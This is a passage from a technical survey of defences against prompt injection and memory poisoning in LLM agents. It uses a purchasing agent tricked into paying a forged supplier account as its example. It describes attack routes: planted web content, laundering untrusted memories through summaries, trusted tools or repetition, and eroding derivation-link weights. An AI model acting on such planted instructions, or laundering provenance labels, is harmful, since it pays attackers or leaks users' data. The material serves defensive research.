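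A search index can also mix text from sessions that seem separate. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that one of its message searches accepts a session ID but doesn't filter by it. Filtering the results afterwards is unreliable because it can miss relevant messages further down the list. If a search returns ten messages and eight belong to other sessions, the application is left with only two. Neo4j recommends separate workspaces or databases, with an authorisation check before each memory operation.

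The survey also describes *MemLeak*, a study in which searches of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Separate stores, filters by owner and checks on the returned entries each blocked this leak. The purchasing agent's filter would have to use the trust level of the session that wrote each entry, because the same employee owns both sets of notes and a filter by owner would not separate them.

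Text can also pass from a low-trust agent to a privileged one when the first summarises it for the second. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) describes a reader agent that can't send email and an actor agent that can. The reader gives the actor a structured summary with the sender, subject, body summary and action items, and a program checks its format. The body summary and action items can still contain an attacker's instruction in ordinary words. When Ma and colleagues adapted this defence to persistent memory and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 60 of 120 trials, compared with 97 of 120 without a defence.

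Separating memory stores cannot stop an employee from copying an account number out of a browsing session and into a payment request, where it arrives as the user's own instruction. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memory from the main model until someone approves it, but still treats whatever the user types as trusted. A payment form that offers only approved payees would prevent this mistake, because the employee would have nowhere to paste a new account number.

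### Passing only a few fixed fields

Separate memory leads to repeated work. Rezazadeh and colleagues found that when half the questions from five users overlapped, sharing memory cut resource calls by up to 61% compared with isolated memory. The study separated memory by user, not by trust level, but sessions of different trust would repeat work for the same reason.

The payments session also loses context, such as the supplier's promise of a discount or plan to deliver the order in two parts. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or isolate each agent completely. A narrow channel between the two stores would let the payments session receive a delivery date without loading the browsing notes.

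*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a channel. One agent reads the untrusted text and fills in a form, and the privileged agent sees only the completed form. Every field must be a whole number, a decimal number, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a list the developer wrote. No field accepts free text, so an attacker cannot write an instruction in the form.

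The researchers tried this with three agents. For a shopping agent, each product review became two scores from 0 to 10, one for support and one for relevance. For a calendar agent, an email thread became a list of meeting times chosen from fixed slots. For a coding agent, a bug report became a bug type, file numbers and line numbers. The injected instructions never succeeded against the defended agents. The researchers also limited the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. A builder should limit the size of each number for the same reason.

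### Why a valid field can hold the wrong account

A numeric field accepts the attacker's bank account number as well as the supplier's. Check digits don't help, because they catch typing errors and the attacker's account is real. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they defend against, since it doesn't change the agent's task. That excludes the purchasing attack, which supplies a false account number and leaves the task the same.

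Putting a value into a fixed format therefore shouldn't make it trusted. In PerMIT, a summary with fixed fields stays untrusted when the agent saves it to memory. Jiang and colleagues note that trust in their system refers to a value's source and authorisation, not to whether it is true.

A builder should assume that the attacker chooses the value of every field, and then ask what the worst permitted value could do. For the purchasing agent, the channel might look like this:

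| Field | Permitted values | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | A date in the next 12 months | None, if it affects only scheduling |
| Invoice amount | A positive number | No more than the unpaid part of the purchase order |
| Supplier | A choice from the approved list | Same supplier as on the purchase order |
| New bank details reported | Yes or no | If yes, hold the payment until staff call the supplier |

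The form has no field for an account number. The payments session takes the number from a supplier record that only finance staff can change. An attacker could still use the last field to delay a payment and cause a needless phone call, but not to supply a new account number.

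## Labelling memories with their origin and keeping the label through summaries

Separate stores keep the attacker's account number out of the payments session, but also the supplier's discounts and delivery plans. Provenance labels let both sessions use one store. Each note has a label recording where it came from, and an action gate, a check outside the model, checks this label before a payment goes through. This works only if the label stays with the note whenever the agent summarises or copies it.

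### What a label has to record

The purchasing agent wrote the note about the supplier's new account, but the bank details came from the supplier's page. If the note's label names only the writer and not the source, the account number looks like the agent's own knowledge.

| Field | Example for the supplier note | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The purchasing agent | Shows which person, agent or tool made the entry |
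| Source | The supplier's page, with a fingerprint of its text | Shows where the claim came from and whether the page has changed since |
| Session | A browsing session on 3 March | Helps an operator find other notes from the same session |
| Time | 10:42 on 3 March | Shows which later sessions could have loaded the note |
| Parent memories | An older note about the supplier | Connects the note to earlier memories that may have influenced it |
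| Trust level | Untrusted | Limits which actions the note can justify |

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores most of these fields with every memory, along with a fingerprint of the whole context at the time of writing. It uses four trust levels: trusted, derived from trusted memories, derived from untrusted memories, and external. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the user's original request and the permission under which the agent saved the memory. They would quarantine any memory whose origin nobody can establish.

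### Setting the label from the channel

The harness has to set the label. The model can't do it reliably because it may be acting on the attacker's text, and the attacker can lie in that text about where it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) bases the label on the channel through which the content arrived: the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing, or anything else, which counts as untrusted. If an attacker adds "[Finance-verified]" to the supplier's page, the text still arrives through the web browser, so the harness labels it untrusted.

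A certificate or signed response can prove that a result came from the right tool, but a genuine browser tool will still return an attacker's page. Ouyang and Hou therefore treat tool results as only partly trusted if outsiders can influence what the tool reads.

The harness also needs somewhere to keep the label. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that stores labels in a file's inode, the record where the operating system keeps the file's metadata. The label persists across sessions and applies whichever path the agent uses to open the file. Programs outside the shell can still change the label, so the builder has to trust them. If the harness copies memory files between machines, the builder should check that the labels are copied too.

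In the PerMIT design by Jiang and colleagues, the system never relabels a stored memory. When a person confirms the displayed text, the system saves a trusted copy beside the untrusted original. Changing the label in place would make it hard to tell who approved what.

### What a signature leaves out

MemLineage signs each memory with the writer's private key. The signature covers both the text and the label, so editing either one invalidates it. The system also adds each memory to an append-only log, in which even a deletion leaves an entry. These measures protect labels from someone who can edit the store. However, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that tamper-evident formats can reveal a change to a memory but not whether its content is harmful.

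A valid signature shows who wrote a memory, but not which sources the writer relied on. If the agent summarises the attacker's page and signs the summary, the signature will still be valid.

Ouyang and Hou showed this with a two-session test. In the first session, an agent read a vendor's document and saved a summary under the user's identity. In the second, it loaded only the summary and tried to send an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and had no recorded parent, so the email went out. With MemLineage, the summary kept its link to the vendor's document, and the gate blocked the email.

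### Labels that last for one run

Some defences already track labels, but only while the agent works on a single task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels data as it moves between the model and its tools. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and combined data takes the lower label, as under the low-water mark. A policy can then allow a payment only if both the decision to pay and the account number are trusted.

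Under this rule, one web page could make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids that by storing the page in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have an isolated model without tools extract information from it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL uses the same pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL labels inputs by provenance and applies its policies just before a tool runs.

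In the formal model of FIDES, labels on stored data don't carry over to the next run. A tool that saves untrusted text gives the stored data an untrusted label, but when the task finishes, the planning loop returns only the labelled response to the user. If a later payments session loads the note through a memory tool that the developer has marked as trusted, the attacker's account number becomes trusted too. Chen and colleagues compared 12 defences, including FIDES and CaMeL, and found none that explicitly protects the integrity of stored memory.

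A harness can close this storage gap by saving the labels with the memories and reloading both. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between queries, starts its check of each new plan from a set of existing labels. Ouyang and Hou suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage, which would supply labels for the memories that FIDES loads.

### Three ways to launder a memory

Saving labels doesn't help if the agent can make a copy of an untrusted note that looks trusted. Louck identifies three ways this can happen and proposes a defence called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable).

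The agent can make untrusted content look trusted by summarising it. Suppose the agent reads the supplier's page and writes "Supplier moved to a new bank in March" with the new account number. If the harness labels this as the agent's own writing, the record no longer shows that the information came from a web page. TMA-NM prevents this by giving a summary the least trusted label among its sources, the same rule that Hu and colleagues use.

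A trusted tool can make untrusted text look trusted by repeating it. For example, the company might use its own document converter to turn the supplier's page into a table. The converter is genuine, but the account number in its output is still the attacker's. TMA-NM gives the output the least trusted label among the arguments and memories that went into the call, without analysing what happens inside the tool. An output counts as trusted only if all its inputs are trusted and the tool is on an approved list.

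An attacker could also put the same account number on a web page, in an email and in a forum post, so that the agent saves three matching notes. A defence that counts matching notes would treat this repetition as agreement and accept the number. TMA-NM counts only independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. These sources must have separate identities and administrators and must not get their data from the same place. By default, TMA-NM requires two such sources, or the user's fresh approval of the specific action.

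### Louck's three theorems

Louck ranks trust from untrusted, through agent, to trusted. A defence *D* gives each memory *x* a rank *D*(*x*). The defence is malleable if an attacker can find some laundering step *t*, or chain of steps, for which

*D*(*t*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

without genuine approval from trusted sources or the user. Louck proves three results about a gate that must never let an untrusted memory cause a consequential action without such approval:

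- **Insufficiency.** A gate fails if it decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation link that depends on that content. The attack has three steps: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, and act on it.
- **Necessity.** Without a record of origin made at the write step, some sequence of events leads to a forbidden action.
- **Sufficiency.** A gate never allows a forbidden action if it decides from the recorded origin and raises trust only through enough independent trusted sources or fresh user approval.

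The proofs cover a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. A program called TLC checked every state the model could reach. For the sufficiency result, it checked 3,270 states and found no violation.

As a step towards larger systems, Louck also ran TLC from every state that satisfied a safety condition, including states the model could never reach, and confirmed that no single action broke the condition. Louck then argued by hand that this result doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. A fully machine-checked proof for systems of any size remains future work.

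The theorems assume that an attacker can use paraphrasing to change a memory's text and its derivation link, but not its recorded origin. Under this assumption, a gate that relies on the origin is safe, while one that relies on the text or the link can fail. A builder gets the same guarantee only if the real harness records every origin correctly and prevents the language model from changing the record.

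### How TMA-NM performed

Louck compared five approaches on eight models from six vendors. The tasks included making payments and purchases, changing settings and sending data. The table pools the results across models, and the laundering column averages the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed when trusted sources agreed | Legitimate actions run without confirmation when no trusted source agreed |
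|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels for one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each laundering route, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the attack success rate is 2.0%. With Mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them, half of the attacks on the undefended agent succeeded, compared with none of 96 under TMA-NM. The labels survived the rewriting because the monitor kept them in its own record instead of reading them back from the text.

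These results are better evidence about TMA-NM's gate than about the competing products, because Louck wrote a simplified rule to represent each rival approach. The rule for single-session labels treats everything loaded from memory as trusted, so its results had to match the undefended agent's. It illustrates the gap that such labels leave between sessions, but it isn't a test of FIDES or CaMeL.

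In the main benchmark, the monitor also supplied the correct origin of each memory. The zeros therefore show that the gate works when the labels are right, but they don't measure how often a real harness would label memories correctly. Louck acknowledges that the monitor might fail to connect an account number to its sources if the model pieces the number together from several fragments in its context without passing them through a tool.

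Attackers can also gain control of trusted sources. When Louck gave the attacker control of two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source brought the rate back to zero, but a legitimate action supported by only two sources would then need the user's confirmation.

### MemLineage's derivation graph

MemLineage records each memory in a graph, with links from the memories that may have influenced it. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1. The simplest method links every memory in the context to the new memory the agent writes, with weight 1. Another method uses a second model to estimate how much each earlier memory influenced the new one. A third uses the model's internal attention values, but it requires an open model, and Ouyang and Hou leave its evaluation to later work.

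A threshold *τ* decides which links count. The trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the link from parent *p* to new memory *c*, then

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

A note with one external parent and five trusted ones is therefore external if the external link is above the threshold. If no link is above the threshold, the default setting labels the note trusted. Raising the threshold weakens the defence because fewer links count.

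Chains of summaries make the threshold harder to choose. Ouyang and Hou considered a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and then multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further step. The weight of the last link in a chain of *K* steps is

*w*<sub>K</sub> = 0.9 × 0.7<sup>K − 1</sup>

| Steps from the web page | Weight of the last link | Counts at a threshold of 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
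| 2 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.22 | No |

The fourth summary is still untrusted, but the fifth becomes trusted if it has no other strong parent, even though both may contain the same attacker's account number.

Lowering the threshold to 0.10 preserves the label through the seventh link, which has a weight of about 0.106, but not the eighth, which has a weight of about 0.074. If the agent rewrites its purchasing handbook every week from the previous version, the attacker's text could lose its label within two months. The weights 0.9 and 0.7 come from a scripted judge, so nobody knows how quickly a real judge's scores would fall. With the simplest method, every link keeps a weight of 1, so the label survives a chain of any length as long as the threshold is below 1.

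### How MemLineage performed

Ouyang and Hou first tested three scripted attacks, using the simplest weighting method. Without a defence, all three succeeded. Signatures alone stopped an attacker without a valid key, but not poisoned experience records or text the agent had summarised itself. MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed both the attacker's and the agent's behaviour, so each result shows whether the mechanism works in one case, not how often it would work in practice.

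Tests with live models were small. In the two-session email task, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 25% of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%. GPT-5.4-mini sent it in 20% of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, where the interval extends to 28%. GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email, so its trials did not test the defence.

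The researchers also used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, combining three user tasks with two attacker goals. In the ordinary setup, only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence, which left little room for a defence to improve the result. The researchers then made the agent treat records in tool output as trusted instructions. After this change, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage.

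The difference is clear on these cases, but six cases are too few to estimate the remaining risk well. The true success rate could be as high as 39% even if the cases were independent, and they aren't, because they share tasks and goals. AgentDojo also has no memory between sessions, and the researchers supplied the trusted sources by hand. The test therefore shows that the gate can use labels to block a payment, but it doesn't show that the labels survive from one session to the next.

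The labels add little delay. Writing a memory took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took less than 0.1, far less than a call to a language model takes.

### Tracing influence after the fact

A harness can also look for the influence of untrusted content after a run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how such content led to a sensitive tool call. It saves labels with each memory, stores its whole graph at the end of a session, and reloads the labels and graph in the next.

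When the agent makes a sensitive call, NeuroTaint compares the call with each untrusted source that could have reached it. It checks for a planted marker, shared wording and similar meaning, and it also compares the call with small sections of long pages. If it finds no match, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source. This can catch a page that led the agent to make a payment even if none of the page's words appear in the payment.

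The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influenced the sensitive action in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200, a recall of 93.5%. It wrongly flagged 16 of the others, so 92.1% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Of the 30 scenarios that crossed sessions or agents, NeuroTaint found 28 and FIDES found 5. FIDES was at a disadvantage because it is designed to enforce policies within a run, but the result fits the loss of labels described above.

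As with DASGuard, false alarms would outnumber real detections if poisoning were rare. If untrusted text influenced 10 of 1,000 sensitive actions, NeuroTaint would find about nine of them and also flag about 79 harmless ones. The false alarms would probably cluster in work where a source and an action merely share a topic, since NeuroTaint flagged all 14 such scenarios in the benchmark. For example, NeuroTaint could flag a correct payment to a supplier because the payment and the supplier's web page concern the same company.

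NeuroTaint audits completed runs, so it can't stop a transfer. It also doesn't sign its labels, and Ouyang and Hou point out that someone who can edit the memory store could therefore change them.

### Can an attacker launder a derivation record?

Louck argues that derivation records are unsafe because laundering can break the links. MemLineage is the main example. Ouyang and Hou found that this can indeed happen when they tried three attacks designed around their own system's weaknesses:

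- If the agent saved a note without recording its untrusted parent, the note became trusted.
- If the judge gave the untrusted parent a weight of 0.20 and the threshold was 0.30, the link didn't count. At a weight of 0.50, it did.
- After five summaries with falling weights, the label disappeared, as in the table above.

NeuroTaint's errors also suggest that estimating influence is risky. It missed 7 of 42 cases in which the content had gone through several rounds of rewriting. An attacker could try to create such cases, since each summary makes the connection to the original content harder to see.

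But the argument is weaker against MemLineage's simplest method. If the harness records everything in the context as a parent with full weight, paraphrasing cannot remove the link. Louck's test of derivation records used a different rule, which treated a memory as trusted when no strong link remained. That rule matches MemLineage's default, but the test's laundering step removed the link before the rule applied.

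Louck also tested a stricter rule that blocks a memory unless it has a clear link to a trusted source. On three models, this cut the success rate of summarised attacks from 78% to zero. The rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Attacks that went through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the output had a genuine link to that tool. A builder who uses derivation links should therefore also copy the labels of a tool's inputs to its output, as TMA-NM does.

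With that addition, the two designs are similar. TMA-NM also has to know which sources went into a summary before it can pass on their labels. Louck accepts that derivation records would be safe if they carried an origin label that laundering couldn't remove, but counts such a system as a version of TMA-NM. The practical question is whether the harness records the links between summaries and sources itself or lets a model decide which links matter.

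Even automatic recording can miss a parent. MemLineage's software keeps only the most recent set of retrieved memories as possible parents of the next note. If the agent loads a note about the supplier and then searches for a purchase order, the supplier note may still be in its context but missing from the new note's parents. To avoid this, the harness should count everything in the context as a parent. As another safeguard, Ouyang and Hou's strict setting refuses sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parent, but in their tests it also blocked a genuine reminder that the user had saved directly.

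### Does blanket distrust lose too much?

The opposite complaint is that broad labels make too much memory unusable, as happened to files under Biba's low-water mark. *APPA* (2026) includes a proof that a run's label can only stay the same or become more restrictive as the agent reads more.

Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions (bank transfers, emails, file access and requests to other services) in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A gate that checked the context as a whole blocked all 13. A gate that checked each parameter, such as the recipient or the amount, separately completed 9 of them and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied. It sometimes replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted record, such as the account number on a verified bill.

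This result is good evidence against judging a whole session by its worst input, but not against TMA-NM. Louck's gate also checks the specific value that matters, such as the payee, so it needn't block a payment just because an unrelated web page is in the context. The result also doesn't show that estimated weights are useful, because the improvement came from checking parameters separately, which a builder can do while giving every link full weight.

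Louck's results support part of the complaint. When Louck removed TMA-NM's way of raising trust, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 96% to 77%. Distrusting everything derived from the web is safe, but some legitimate work depends on outside information, so there needs to be a way to raise trust in it.

Both comparisons favour the designs of the researchers who ran them. Ouyang and Hou chose the 13 mixed cases to show where broad labels lose usefulness. A gate that judged the whole context had allowed all four harmless tasks in an earlier set, because none needed untrusted material for a sensitive action. Louck chose laundering attacks that break links, and a benchmark in which the origin labels were correct. Neither test measures how often a real purchasing agent would face a mixed context or lose a link.

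A harness can sometimes avoid choosing between a broad label and a risky guess. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which inputs influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone. For example, the harness could remove the supplier's page from the context and rewrite a note about delivery dates using only the purchase order. The new note could carry a trusted label even if the estimate was wrong, because the page wasn't there to influence the wording. The harness would still have to make sure that the page hadn't influenced the rewriting request or the purchase order.

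## Checking what a loaded memory may authorise

The harness can enforce the label on the supplier note by checking it before sending the payment and blocking the payment if the check fails. If the harness only shows the label to the model, the model may ignore it, even when the label is correct.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the difference. Six models each worked as a back-office assistant in five runs of 60 simulated sessions and came across 150 planted items in the documents they read. The table shows the share of these items that later caused a wrong action.

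| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The last column assumes a user who approves one in ten false requests, and all of Llama's remaining failures came from such approvals.

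In all 990 cases where a model used a memory and had both a trusted and an untrusted entry, it picked the trusted one. When the models had only an untrusted entry, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it, while Terra did so in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. The first account number for a new supplier is a case like this, because the agent has no older number to prefer.

Showing the label may not be enough, even for a builder who uses Sonnet. The planted texts were simple templates not designed to get around the labels, and the next version of a model may treat labels differently.

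### Reading, planning and supplying a value

A rule needs to specify what an untrusted memory may do. For any loaded memory, a builder has to answer three questions:

- May the model read it?
- May it influence what the model decides to do?
- May it supply a value, such as a payee, to a sensitive tool?

Labelling a memory "untrusted" doesn't make clear whether a model may use it for a draft that would have no outside effect. When the models Motwani tested had only untrusted memory for such a draft, Terra used it in 107 of 114 cases and Gemini in none of 155.

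Untrusted text that influences an agent's plan can do harm even if every value the agent uses is correct. Suppose a supplier's page falsely claims that the supplier will cancel all orders unless customers pay today, and the agent pays the supplier's genuine account three weeks early. A check on the payee would allow the payment, because the account number came from the company's own records.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* puts the FIDES policy, which checks both the decision and the values, into symbols. Let *ℓ* be the label on the decision to call a tool and *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> the label on argument *i*. The policy sets a limit *π* for the decision and *π*<sub>i</sub> for each argument. The call may run without a person's approval only if

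*ℓ* ⊑ *π* and *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> ⊑ *π*<sub>i</sub> for every *i*

where ⊑ means "is at least as trusted as". The early payment fails the condition on *ℓ*, because the page was in the context when the agent decided to pay.

Three designs answer the questions differently:

| Design | May the model read untrusted memory? | May it influence the plan? | May it supply a sensitive value? |
|---|---|---|---|
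| ClawMMU | Yes | Yes, but not under a standing permission | Only if the owner approves |
| FIDES, with its trusted-action policy | Yes, but reading it restricts later actions | Not for consequential actions, unless a person approves the call | Only if a person approves the call |
| PerMIT | Only after approval | Only through what the harness displays | Only after approval for that tool |

### The forged account in ClawMMU

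ClawMMU, the design by Hu and colleagues, ranks content by authority. Web pages and tool results get the lowest level, Evidence, which the model may read but not act on. The user's messages get the highest level, Policy. The harness checks these levels at four points:

1. *Map* labels content as it enters the context. The supplier's page came through a tool, so its false account number is Evidence.
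2. *Derive* labels whatever the model saves. The agent's note about the new account is also Evidence.
3. *Reload* checks the label when a later session loads the note. The note is still Evidence, and the harness also checks whether the owner has since revoked its source.
4. *Authorize* checks the arguments of a tool call. The payee traces back to the supplier's page, so the harness refuses the payment unless the owner approves it.

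*Derive* follows the inheritance rule described earlier, so a memory gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and the model counts as an Evidence input. The harness may load the memory only in tasks and sessions where every input is allowed, and it keeps a list of all the memory's sources. Under the inheritance rule, even if an employee dictates the right account number and the agent writes it in a note, the note is still Evidence. A payment that relies on the note would need the owner's approval, so a harness should also save the employee's original message.

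For *authorize* to work, someone has to review each tool and mark every argument as checked, safe to take from anywhere, or uncovered. The harness refuses any call that uses an uncovered argument. It gives the lowest authority to any value it can't trace, which stops the model from inventing a payee. Hu and colleagues consider a wrong "safe" marking the main remaining risk. For example, if a reviewer marked the payment amount as safe, a web page could change how much the company pays.

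ClawMMU doesn't control the model's choice to call a tool. According to Hu and colleagues, that would require the harness to understand what the content means and how the model reasons about it. They also claim that untrusted content can't trigger an external action such as a payment. That claim is too strong if every value in the payment is trusted, because the false cancellation threat could still cause an early payment to the right account.

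Hu and colleagues had not implemented ClawMMU when they published it in October 2026. They planned to measure how often attacks succeed and how often the owner has to approve an action.

### Hiding the text in PerMIT

PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, hides untrusted text from the model that plans and calls tools. This protected model receives an opaque handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the text. A second model, the quarantined reader, can search the text but has no tools.

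Suppose an earlier session has stored the altered supplier page. A payment then works like this:

1. An employee types a request to pay the supplier's latest invoice.
2. The protected model asks the reader for the supplier's account number and receives a handle. It would receive the same handle if the reader had found nothing.
3. The protected model gives the handle to the payment tool as the payee.
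4. The harness pauses the call and looks up the value. It shows the exact account number, its source and the employee's request to a person, or to another model acting as a verifier.
5. If the reviewer approves, the harness sends exactly that number to the tool and saves a trusted copy for use with that tool. If the reviewer rejects it, no payment goes out.

A command hidden in the page can't change the protected model's plan, because the model never receives it. The false account number still reaches step 4, where the reviewer has to recognise it as false.

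Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this interface and checked the proofs for the single-user case in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Under Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is exactly what the user typed or approved for that tool. This holds whatever the attacker writes and however the models behave.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, *ρ*<sub>1</sub> and *ρ*<sub>2</sub>, with the same starting state, typed requests, schedule and random choices. Only the untrusted content differs. Let *DT* be the complete record of what the harness displayed and what the user decided, and let *Beh* be the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

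*DT*(*ρ*<sub>1</sub>) = *DT*(*ρ*<sub>2</sub>) ⟹ *Beh*(*ρ*<sub>1</sub>) = *Beh*(*ρ*<sub>2</sub>)

An attacker therefore can't change what the agent does without also changing the display record, so an investigator can look there for the cause.

Both theorems assume that the harness labels content by its source, never alters a stored item and displays values faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value really intends to use it with that tool, but a careless person or a mistaken verifier may approve one without that intent. Reasoning Integrity assumes that what the user types doesn't depend on what the screen shows, but someone could read a false claim there and type it into the next request. Neither theorem covers a compromised harness or information that leaks through timing.

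### What the Trojan Hippo results test

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email later causes an agent to leak private data. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and memory system. When PerMIT used a model as its verifier, no attacks succeeded on any of the four main models.

The verifiers may have stopped few of the attacks. When the researchers made the gate approve every request, attacks still succeeded only 0–10% of the time. The reader often returned clean text or refused the attack, so few harmful values reached the gate. The success rates of zero are therefore weak evidence that a verifier can recognise an attack. If each rate comes from 20 cases, as in the configurations Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, the 95% upper bound on a rate of zero is 14%. The attacks also tried to send data to an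 attacker's address, which is probably easier to spot than a false account number for a real supplier.

The verifiers also wrongly rejected harmless values. Models that checked their own requests rejected 9–14% of them, and two small Qwen models rejected 8–32%. The larger Qwen model was better with some agents and worse with others, so a builder has to test a verifier with the agent it will check.

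### Reusing an approved value

In PerMIT, an approval covers one exact value and one tool, and it lasts as long as the harness keeps the trusted copy. It doesn't restrict the amount, purpose or date. If an employee approves a new account number to pay £40 for a sample, the agent could later send £90,000 to the same account without asking, even for another supplier's invoice.

The approval isn't tied to a particular field either. If someone approves a string of digits as a payment reference, the payment tool also accepts those digits as a payee. A builder can limit the damage by making a separate tool for large payments, because an approval for one tool doesn't carry over to another.

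In TMA-NM, Louck prevents approvals from being reused by tying each one to the tool, value, amount and time, and to a random nonce that the harness accepts only once. If the payee changes between approval and payment, the approval no longer applies. The user has to approve the next payment separately, even if it depends on the same unconfirmed number.

### What the approval screen should show

A payment request can look harmless if the screen shows only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer needs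 to know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers approved or rejected actions on one of four screens. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
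| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Passing a bank account through notes and a handbook involves such a chain.

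For the purchasing agent, the screen should quote the employee's request and show the payee and amount that the harness will actually send. It could then display this explanation: "The agent copied this account number from a web page on 3 March. The last 14 payments to this supplier went to a different account." The reviewer should be able to open that web page and those payment records. If the harness can't trace the number, the screen should show that its source is unknown.

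PerMIT also separates facts that the harness records from claims in the untrusted text. The harness records that a value came from a tool, but the attacker may have written a line such as "Supplier finance department". A preview from the reader can also mislead, so the approval applies to the exact value on the final screen.

Software can stop some harmful actions before anyone has to review them. Hossain and colleagues used the record behind their screen as an automatic gate for two small models. Unauthorised actions went through in 6 of 120 malicious runs with one model, down from 52, and in 7 with the other, down from 58. The gate can block a file made from forbidden data, but only if it has a written restriction to check the file against. If the instruction is only "Pay the supplier", the gate can't determine which of two account numbers is right.

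### Why a person may approve the false account

Jiang and colleagues point out that an approval screen can expose an instruction by showing it without the text that made it look normal. This does not expose a false fact, such as a wrong account number, in the same way. An employee who checks the number against the altered supplier page will find a match.

Asking the employee for the number can be worse than showing it for approval. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but Motwani acknowledges that a real user might copy the planted value from the same email. The harness would then save the attacker's number as the user's own statement. An approval screen at least shows where the number came from. If the agent has to ask, the form should include a field for where the employee found the answer, and an answer copied from the email should stay untrusted.

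Motwani varied the chance that the simulated user would approve a false value. With Llama, attacks succeeded 0%, 4.7%, 10.0% and 15.3% of the time when that chance was 0%, 10%, 30% and 50%. These rates look low partly because only a third of the planted items filled a gap in what the user had told the agent. The rest either contradicted a value from the user, in which case the harness used the user's value, or tried to start an extra action, which the harness blocked. Among the gap-filling items, the success rate was therefore close to the user's error rate. A false account number for a new supplier would thus be caught about as often as the person approving it notices the error.

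Volunteers in the Hossain study approved 24–55% of harmful requests, well above the 10% that Motwani assumed in the main results. The tasks differ, so those rates don't transfer directly. But half the requests in the Hossain study were harmful, and a finance employee who sees one false account in a thousand may look less carefully than the volunteers did.

### How often the agent asks

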